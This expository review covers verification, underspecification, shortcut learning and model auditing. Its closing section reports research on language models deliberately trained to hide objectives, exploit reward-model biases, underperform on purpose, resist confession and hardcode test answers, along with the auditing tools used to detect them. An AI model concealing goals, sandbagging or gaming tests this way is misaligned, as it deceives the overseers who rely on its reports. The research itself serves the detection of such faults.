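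Nearly a third of the claims concern the tiny sentence networks, and without those claims the winner's share falls to 91%. Because the proposers also choose or shrink networks to give the tools a chance of success, neither figure is an estimate of how often verification would work on networks in commercial use.

Most of the claims about pictures concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when the colour values in a given picture change by no more than a small amount. If each value in a picture 32 pixels square may move by one level up or down, there are up to 3 to the power 3,072 possible versions, or about 10 to the power 1,466. One proof covers all of them, which no amount of testing could do. But these versions are a negligible share of the 10 to the power 7,398 possible pictures of that size, and proofs around every picture in a large test set would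 hardly increase that share.

The vision transformers are especially relevant because language models use the same kind of architecture. The proposers reduced them to two or three layers, which left networks that classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 61.5% of the claims. The figure would be higher on a random sample of pictures, because the proposers had removed the claims that a simple method could prove. They had also removed claims for which they found a counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 claims, but the proposers warn that a set with so few false claims may not expose a faulty verifier. The judges marked ten of ACT's answers on other sets as incorrect.

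A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove claims about it. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but the winner proved every claim about it. Some of those claims covered changes to only one pixel, while others covered changes to all 150,528 colour values.

No tool proved any of the 45 claims about the traffic-sign networks. The winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them, although the best of the three networks classifies 96% of German test signs correctly. The verifier was useful here because it found failures that the accuracy score had not revealed.

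Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate. One such network classifies 84% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was right and would stay the same if each colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, gets 57% right, with proofs for 35%.

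Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main track, the judges counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers wrote mostly with an AI coding tool in two months, had none. The true numbers could be higher, because the judges usually don't know the right answer in advance and learn that a proof is false only when another tool produces a counterexample. Many verifiers also don't account for the rounding in computer arithmetic, which can matter when a result is close to a limit. The organisers eventually want each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

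### Language models

These methods are hard to apply even to an old, small language model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, from input to output. They know of no earlier result for a model of that size. A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, and they allowed each number to change by a thousandth or two. By their estimate, that is 3–7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. Changes this small cannot turn one sentence into another, so the result doesn't cover what the model does with a rephrased question.

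The full-depth check also estimates part of its error by sampling and doubles the estimate to be safe. Because the resulting bound relies on a sample, it is not a proof in the strict sense, although Zhang and colleagues call their results sound and found no counterexample in 450 combinations of input and region size.

Real changes of wording are much larger. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in each test sentence with a synonym, and GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed 21% of the time. In those cases, the claim that the prediction stays the same is false, so a better verifier could only refute it. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, so they bound the outputs of single layers instead. They hope to chain the layers together, which requires every possible output of one layer to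 fall inside the region already checked for the next. At one layer of GPT-2, the region they could check was about five times too small.

Memory is another obstacle, because bound propagation normally keeps the weights and the lines on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes. They halved the peak memory for such a network by dividing the work between two processors, but this made the bounds much looser in deeper networks.

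Testing every possible text instead is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier which can only submit texts and read the answers needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are texts. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods that use the weights have so far been limited to small networks, but predicts that they will become able to check individual properties of models with billions of parameters. That forecast is plausible given what happened with ACAS Xu, but somebody would still have to specify the properties.

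### Properties that nobody can write down

Engineers can often specify what a controller must do. In one competition set, the claim is that a system that starts in a safe state will stay in safe states, for all permitted speeds, positions and so on. The winner settled all 12 cases. But the proof concerns a mathematical model of the machine. In the drone set, the proposers replaced the physics of flight with a small network fitted to approximate it, so a proof of stability applies to the real drone only if the approximation is good.

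Nobody has a formula that defines when a picture contains a cat, a scan shows a tumour or an answer is good advice. Local robustness can be written as a formula and is used as a substitute, but it requires only that the network's answer stay the same for inputs close to one whose answer is already known. A network that labels every scan healthy passes this check around every healthy scan.

Researchers have tried to construct specifications from data or from other networks. The competition's sentence networks are meant as filters for chatbots, one of which deals with harmful medical advice. To produce a claim, the proposers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around those lists and asked whether the network puts every point in the box in the same class. A proof covers only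 the small network that sorts the lists, not the language model that produced them, the people who labelled the original sentences, or a paraphrase that falls outside the box. A counterexample is also hard to interpret, because it may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence.

Another set of problems concerns pictures of a car ahead on the road. The proposers trained one network to generate such a picture for a given distance and another to estimate the distance from the picture. They then asked whether the estimate agrees with the given distance. This gives the verifier a precise claim to check, and the winner settled 20 of the 21 claims. But only a comparison with real roads can show whether the generated pictures resemble them.

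A language model can translate a plain-language requirement into formal logic, but the translation may be wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that such translations usually follow the grammar of the formal language but often fail to capture the requirement's meaning, and warns that proofs based on them can give false assurance. *Grading the Graders* (2026) finds the same problem in systems that use a proof checker to verify a language model's reasoning. The checker confirms that each formal statement follows from the ones before, but the model wrote the statements, and they may leave out a case or misstate the question.

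The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that tests can refute claims about how an AI system behaves but can never establish them, and that verification cannot fill this gap as it does for traditional systems. This is too strong as a general claim, since the competition's tools proved many hundreds of claims about networks. His argument is much more convincing for what he calls non-technical systems, whose inputs or outputs are images, sounds or language that people have to interpret. For example, no formal rule leads from the question "What is the capital of France?" to "Paris". Sifakis accepts that people can check such facts without ambiguity, but he thinks that judgements about bias or fairness have no objective value.

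Doctors can agree that a network missed a particular tumour without being able to define tumours in general, and one such case refutes the claim that the network finds them all. To prove the claim, they would need a rule for identifying tumours that covers every scan, including future ones.

Refuting a claim about a network still depends on someone finding a case where the claim fails. Theory shows that a developer can plant faults that no efficient inspection can find. Experiments in which people search for planted faults can therefore measure the searchers' skill, but they cannot guarantee that a network has no such faults.

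## Experiments on why good test scores can mislead

A network can score well on thousands of fresh test cases and still fail on slightly different ones. Researchers can study how this happens because a network, unlike an aircraft, is easy to copy and alter. They can build fifty versions that differ in one respect and give them all the same new test.

### Fifty networks from one recipe

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on held-out data, the test cases that developers keep out of training.

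Their simplest illustration is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days *D* that person stays infectious. Early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. A disease with β = 0.3 that lasts ten days fits the counts, and so does one with β = 1.2 that lasts one day. At the peak, the first makes 30% of the population ill at once and the second 1.5%. Since both fit the early counts, the fitting procedure's answer depends on its starting values.

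D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the same photographs. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also took a larger network, already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures, and completed its training 30 times from different random starts. Then they tested every version on ordinary photographs, on artificially damaged copies, and on new photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between versions, in percentage points.

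| Test pictures | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Spread | Larger network: average accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 versions' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Their scores on ordinary pictures were almost no help in predicting which versions would handle damaged pictures better. A developer who kept the version with the best ordinary score would therefore be choosing its resistance to pixelation almost at random.

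A hospital model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead had the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using three network designs and five random seeds for each. On held-out records, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that runs to 100. Doctors diagnose kidney injury from a blood test for creatinine. Staff usually take the blood sample in the morning, but they take extra samples at other hours from patients who need closer monitoring. The hour of a test can therefore predict kidney injury, even though it does not measure kidney function.

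The team shifted the recorded times by a fixed number of hours and deleted blood tests that doctors don't need for the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between versions of the model. Two versions that differed only in their random seed were affected to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed in one version were for different patients, or different moments in their stay, than those that changed in the other. In a preliminary check, a version without access to the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so this information wasn't necessary for a good score, but nothing in the training procedure discouraged its use.

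### Luck on the test set

One version of a model could score higher than another just by luck with the particular test pictures. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times with the same settings. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then scored every run on two separate halves of the test set. The top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage was luck.

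The result changed when the test pictures came from a different source. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, the photograph collection that D'Amour and colleagues had used, and estimated how much their true accuracy varied once luck was removed. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan could not explain the difference. The finding confirms that networks from one recipe differ by more than luck under distribution shift, although the spread on sketches is far smaller than the spread on heavily pixelated pictures.

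The order of the training examples can be enough to make some networks perform much worse than others on new kinds of data. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), networks began with identical weights and learned to judge whether objects in a picture were the same. For the two set-ups that performed best on new kinds of picture, most of the five runs did well on all three new test sets, but one or two did much worse on all of them. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) links such differences between runs in language models to features of the training data and to a bias towards simple rules.

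Random variation also matters when a hospital chooses between two products. If each method's score varies by one point between seeds, the difference between two single models varies by √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. A model that leads by one point then has about a one in four chance of coming from the worse method, however many patients are in the test. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated such comparisons for medical images and concluded that a convincing lead has to exceed three points. They took their one-point spread from studies with between 16 and 188 test cases and warn that it may be too high for larger test sets. Jordan's experiment suggests a reason, since luck would account for much of the spread on so few cases.

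### What X-ray networks used instead of disease

In the kidney example, the network could have ignored the time of day without lowering its score. But sometimes a network will score worse on the held-out test if it ignores a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data for a reason that will not hold in use.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

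Even without the Indiana images, the results showed that the score was inflated. The network's AUROC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It could do so much better on the mixture only by telling the hospitals apart and giving Mount Sinai patients higher risks. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, would give an AUROC of 0.861. They then trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

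To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
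| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network scored higher on X-rays from its training hospitals when the hospital was a stronger clue to the diagnosis. When those hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, this score was the lowest of the five, but it was the only one that predicted the Indiana score reasonably well. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. They also don't show that pooling hospitals is a mistake; the developers' error would mainly have been misjudging how good the network was. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images scored higher at Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which reached 0.756 and 0.725.

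An even more extreme case comes from detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset used to train several published detectors. All the COVID-19 images came from an online collection, much of it cut from figures in scientific papers, and all the others came from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

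DeGrave and colleagues looked for the cause with two explanation methods. One marks the pixels that most influence an answer, and the other redraws a negative X-ray to resemble a positive one. Both highlighted the lungs, but also the left-right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. The team then edited images to test whether these features affected the network's answers. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient about a million-fold. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the odds by about 700.

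Another study, *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, tested COVID-19 networks on healthy patients' X-rays from a source the networks had not trained on. In two of the comparisons, the network still identified 96% of the COVID-19 cases, but it wrongly classified at least 99% of the healthy patients as ill.

Careful data collection reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public COVID-19 dataset, but none in three that medical professionals had curated. Yet networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained on X-rays from a single Spanish region also did badly on X-rays from elsewhere.

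Most of these failures came to light through external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from places or times not used to build it. But external validation can't expose a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over between their datasets, so part of even the reduced external score may reflect positioning rather than disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that relies on detecting the tube could pass a test at any hospital and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

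### Sixteen measurements that two databases share

X-rays contain markers and borders that a network can exploit. In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) found that a model built on a table of heart rates and blood tests can fail too, although such a table seems to offer fewer clues of this kind. They combined several models based on decision trees to predict the average blood pressure of intensive-care patients from their other records. They trained the combined model on 7,167 stays in the MIMIC-III database and tested it on 1,060 patients in the eICU database.

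Their measure was *R*², the share of the variation between patients that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting the group's average for every patient scores 0. A negative value means the predictions are worse than simply using that average. For systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading, *R*² fell from 0.248 in MIMIC-III to −0.024 in eICU.

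Six of the model's 22 inputs were unavailable in eICU, so Azam and Singh had filled them in with typical values from MIMIC-III. To find out whether the filled-in values caused the failure, they trained a new model on the 16 inputs that both databases record, including age, sex, heart rate, temperature, sodium and creatinine. They used only patients with complete records. The new model's *R*² was 0.214 in MIMIC-III and −0.115 in eICU.

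The experiment rules out missing inputs and the method of filling them in as the main explanation, but several others remain possible. The hospitals may measure the same quantity at different times or for different reasons, and the patients may differ in ways that the 16 inputs don't capture. The shared inputs also leave out drugs that change blood pressure. When Azam and Singh gave more weight to MIMIC-III patients who resembled those in eICU, *R*² stayed negative, at −0.141. Rescaling the predictions to correct them raised *R*² to at most 0.024. But they fitted that correction to MIMIC-III data, so it could not adjust for a different average blood pressure in eICU, and such a difference alone can push *R*² below zero.

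Azam and Singh's figures don't establish their conclusion that the 16-input model transferred less well than the 22-input one. The 16-input model had a lower *R*² in eICU, but its typical error was also smaller, at 17.3 against 18.7 millimetres of mercury. Both can't be true if the models are scored on the same patients. The 16-input model was also weak, explaining only about a fifth of the variation in the data it was developed on. A stronger model might transfer better, but developers often don't test for this. Azam and Singh cite a review of 572 prediction studies in intensive care, only 84 of which tested their models on data from other hospitals.

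### Whether simpler models hold up better

If networks fail because they pick up incidental patterns, a model with less room for such patterns might be safer. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that this is true in fields where relationships keep changing, such as medicine and finance. Lukas scored 15 fields on five questions, including whether relationships stay stable over time and whether models transfer between institutions. The scores correctly predicted whether simple or complex models would do better in all five stable fields, including board games and protein structure, and in eight of the ten changing fields. Complex models did better in the stable fields, and Lukas judged that simple models did better in those eight changing fields.

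In the changing fields, Lukas counts a model as the winner if its score falls less, even when the other remains more accurate. In one example, which uses records of deaths in intensive care, a neural network's AUROC fell from 0.954 in 2008–2014 to 0.760 in 2017–2019. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, used nine measurements and went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas gives the win to logistic regression, although the network ranked patients better in every period. The 0.954 was also measured on the network's training data, so part of the fall may reflect the network having memorised patients more than changes in medicine.

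A hospital choosing between the two models would care more about accuracy after the change. In Lukas's figures, the simple model was more accurate then in six of the ten changing fields, the complex one was in three, and they tied in one. Some of the leads are tiny, such as 0.674 against 0.671 for predicting loan defaults. This is some evidence for simple models, but much weaker than 13 successes out of 15 suggests.

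Lukas calls the synthesis exploratory. It includes only fields with published comparisons and has no formal assessment of bias in the studies behind them. The models also differ in more than complexity. In the intensive-care example, experts chose the nine measurements for logistic regression, while the network received every numerical input available. The experts' choice may have helped the logistic regression more than the simplicity of its formula did.

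Other experiments count against a general rule that more complex models do worse on new kinds of data. DeGrave and colleagues tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on their COVID-19 images, and both lost as much performance at new hospitals as the large network did. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores that predict pressure inside the eye from genes. The scores predicted about equally well for British participants in a research database, but their performance varied widely for participants from other backgrounds. In the same group's image experiment, a larger network trained on more data was far more accurate than a smaller one on every kind of damaged picture.

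People can check a simple model for shortcuts, an advantage that accuracy figures don't capture. A doctor who reads the items of a seizure score can see that none of them is the hospital's name, and can remove any item that looks like a shortcut. Lukas recommends that developers train both a simple and a complex model, compare them on data from a later period or another place, and adopt the complex one only if it is clearly better on that data. This is a sensible default because it bases the choice on evidence from the field in question.

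### What language-model benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually named after an ability such as reasoning or medical knowledge. It has construct validity, a term from psychology, if its score reflects that ability. D'Amour and colleagues studied construct validity in BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They trained five copies from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each copy further on an inference benchmark in 20 separate runs. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

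All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the benchmark. But in the training data, sentences that share many words usually follow from each other, so a model can score well by counting shared words. That rule fails for "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer", which share every word although neither implies the other. On a test made of pairs that defeat such rules, the models' scores varied widely, and their benchmark scores barely predicted which would do well (the correlation was 0.07). The benchmark was measuring a mixture of inference and word-matching that differed from model to model.

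Models with similar test scores can also differ in how strongly they reflect social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, and all had nearly equal accuracy. The team also checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between a model's answers and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

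BERT is tiny by current standards, and we can learn little about today's models from its particular mistakes, but the measurement problem remains. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. They found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks define an ability, choose tasks to represent it and score the answers. Lukas cites a survey of more than 80 models trained on medical records, which found that most evaluations relied on narrow benchmarks that could not show whether the models were useful in real care.

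Even a well-designed benchmark loses its value if the answers leak into the training data. Azam and Singh's table had labelled columns, so they could guard against leakage by deleting every input derived from blood pressure. But developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. A model may therefore answer correctly from memory. Leakage doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability being tested, but it makes the score poor evidence of that ability. Testers can write new questions or keep them private, though privacy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good.

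A validated seizure score has one purpose and a known group of patients, whereas people use the same language model to draft contracts, fix software and ask about chest pain, and they phrase their requests in ways that no tester anticipated. Each use needs its own evidence, and nobody has a complete list of uses from which to draw a representative sample. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

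### How often the conditions arise

An experiment can prove that a failure is possible, and a careful one can identify its cause, as swapping the X-ray markers did. How often a system fails in use also depends on how often the triggering conditions occur. ResNet-50 is right about 76% of the time on ordinary photographs and 20% of the time on heavily pixelated ones. Its overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a point if one photograph in 1,000 is that badly pixelated, and by nearly six points if one in ten is. D'Amour and colleagues measured both accuracies, but they deliberately chose the most severe level of pixelation and did not measure how often users submit such pictures.

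## Experiments on whether auditors can find hidden faults

DeGrave and colleagues discovered that networks trained to detect COVID-19 relied on left-right markers in X-rays, but they could not know how many shortcuts they had missed. An experimenter who plants a fault knows what auditors should find and can count how often they find it. Researchers first ran such experiments on image classifiers, and have more recently run them on language models trained to hide something.

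### Saliency maps of a network with random weights

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation that marks the pixels most important to a network's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each pixel would change the answer's score. For a model with two inputs and the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so changing the weights also changes the explanation.

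More elaborate methods give cleaner pictures, and researchers often chose between them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and redrew the map after each step. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on that learning should have changed completely.

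The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, a method that marks broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. A doctor could therefore learn nothing about the network from a crisp outline of the lungs in such a map, since the outline would reflect only the X-ray.

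Two other methods showed why judging maps by eye is risky. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several layers were randomized. But the signs of the pixel values, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, lost all correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The result of the test depends partly on the pictures. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary photographs, clothing and handwritten digits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. Nobody knows what the correct map would look like, so there is nothing to check it against.

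### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

When researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, they know roughly what a correct explanation of the network should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the feature to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as healthy if it moved fewer than 10%.

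One experiment on X-rays of hands compared the maps from four methods with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On the scale used, two unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 with the faulty network, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 with the healthy network, which ignored the tag. The maps tended to highlight the tag whether or not the network used it, so an auditor who trusted them would raise many false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

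The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The team warned only some of them about possible shortcuts.

| Explanation shown | Healthy network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
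| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are medians. Explanations made people less keen on the faulty network, but the only group that clearly rejected it had been both warned and shown concept scores. These scores measure how much an answer depends on a concept the user has named in advance, so somebody must already suspect the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about.

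An explanation can still help an auditor decide where to look, as it did for DeGrave and colleagues, but most of their evidence came from swapping the markers afterwards.

### Transparent models and a three-bathroom apartment

People might be expected to catch an interpretable model's mistakes more easily, because the model needs no second method to explain it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and only some people could see its formula.

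The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. The researchers had invented this apartment to trigger the error.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than others did, even though copying it would have improved their estimates on average. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. This surprised many people, because advocates of transparency often argue that it helps users notice errors.

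The exception was the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing out the layout. Among those participants, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. Designers of opaque systems can use both remedies, asking users for their own judgement first and flagging unusual cases.

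The participants were members of the public who judged one case at a time, with one kind of model. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a neurologist can find faults by reading through the six items of a seizure score before anyone uses it, which is a different task. They also do not address the ethical case for interpretable models.

### Hidden objectives in language models

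Auditors can question a language model, but its makers can train it to conceal things. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second network that scores answers during training, and not to admit it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective.

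*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that teams identified the objective using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. The teams inspected which features became active. Marks and colleagues also introduced the technique of making the model write the *user's* next message, which gets information from outputs alone. A model trained to conceal information when it answers as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else.

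Auditors did worse in a game run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained models to underperform deliberately, and another tried to identify those models. Ten detection methods, including some that examined the models' internal activity and some that retrained the models, failed to identify them reliably.

Games with human investigators are slow, and participants who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 targets from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the targets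 not to confess, and the one that penalised confessions directly worked better.

The investigator chats with a target, uses one extra tool and ends with ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
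| Prefilling: the investigator writes the start of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to internal activity meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. When investigators had to operate text completion themselves, they didn't use it at all in two thirds of the runs.

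Some tools hindered the investigator by producing false leads. Targets under honesty steering often produced false confessions of faults, and the investigator spent its time on those. In other runs, the investigator received good evidence but failed to interpret it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

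The training method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on targets trained with documents and the weaker concealment method. The rate was 22.2% on targets trained with conversations and the stronger method, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those targets. Tools that read or altered internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but slightly lowered it on targets with the stronger concealment training.

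The rules favour the investigator, which knows that there is a planted behaviour to find and pays no penalty for nine wrong guesses. Even so, a clean result would be weak evidence. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a behaviour of this kind, searches with text completion and can dismiss every false lead. If the search finds nothing, the suspicion falls to

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

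For the hardest targets, at a success rate of 22.2%, it falls only to 8%.

### Newer tools on the same targets

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a known behaviour in each of several hundred copies of a base model, then trained one small set of extra weights that made every copy describe its own planted behaviour. When they added those weights to the AuditBench targets, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. They reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58% for text completion, so the improvement may be as small as one percentage point.

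The method found faulty behaviours more easily than their causes. In a reconstruction of Marks's model with 52 planted behaviours, it revealed 16 with the adapter and two without it, but the model's output never stated that it was pursuing reward-model scores. On the models from the UK institute's game, 33% of reports mentioned deliberate underperformance, compared with 16% of reports from AuditBench models that had no such fault. Earlier methods had found no signal, but this difference is only weak evidence about any single model.

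Later work has improved particular tools. *WaXup* (2026) changes how the self-reporting weights are trained and raises the share of correct self-reports by 4.7 points, or 31% in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better form of honesty steering, with which the investigator found 83–91% of behaviours, compared with 35–39% for the original version, though only on the easier targets trained with documents. The poor score in the table therefore reflects one way of building honesty steering and doesn't show that the method is useless.

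An auditor can also fail to find a fault because the model barely exhibits it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of whether 13 AuditBench models showed their documented behaviours, using criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed the behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed, and the paper's own detection method worked on all seven. The comparison model was Qwen3-14B, which is smaller than the model used for the main AuditBench results, so the check doesn't show that those results have the same problem.

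### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. They are probably easier, because developers plant a behaviour by training briefly on a narrow set of examples, and earlier research found that this leaves traces in a model's internal activity even when it processes unrelated text. A fault that emerges from ordinary training could leave more diffuse traces.

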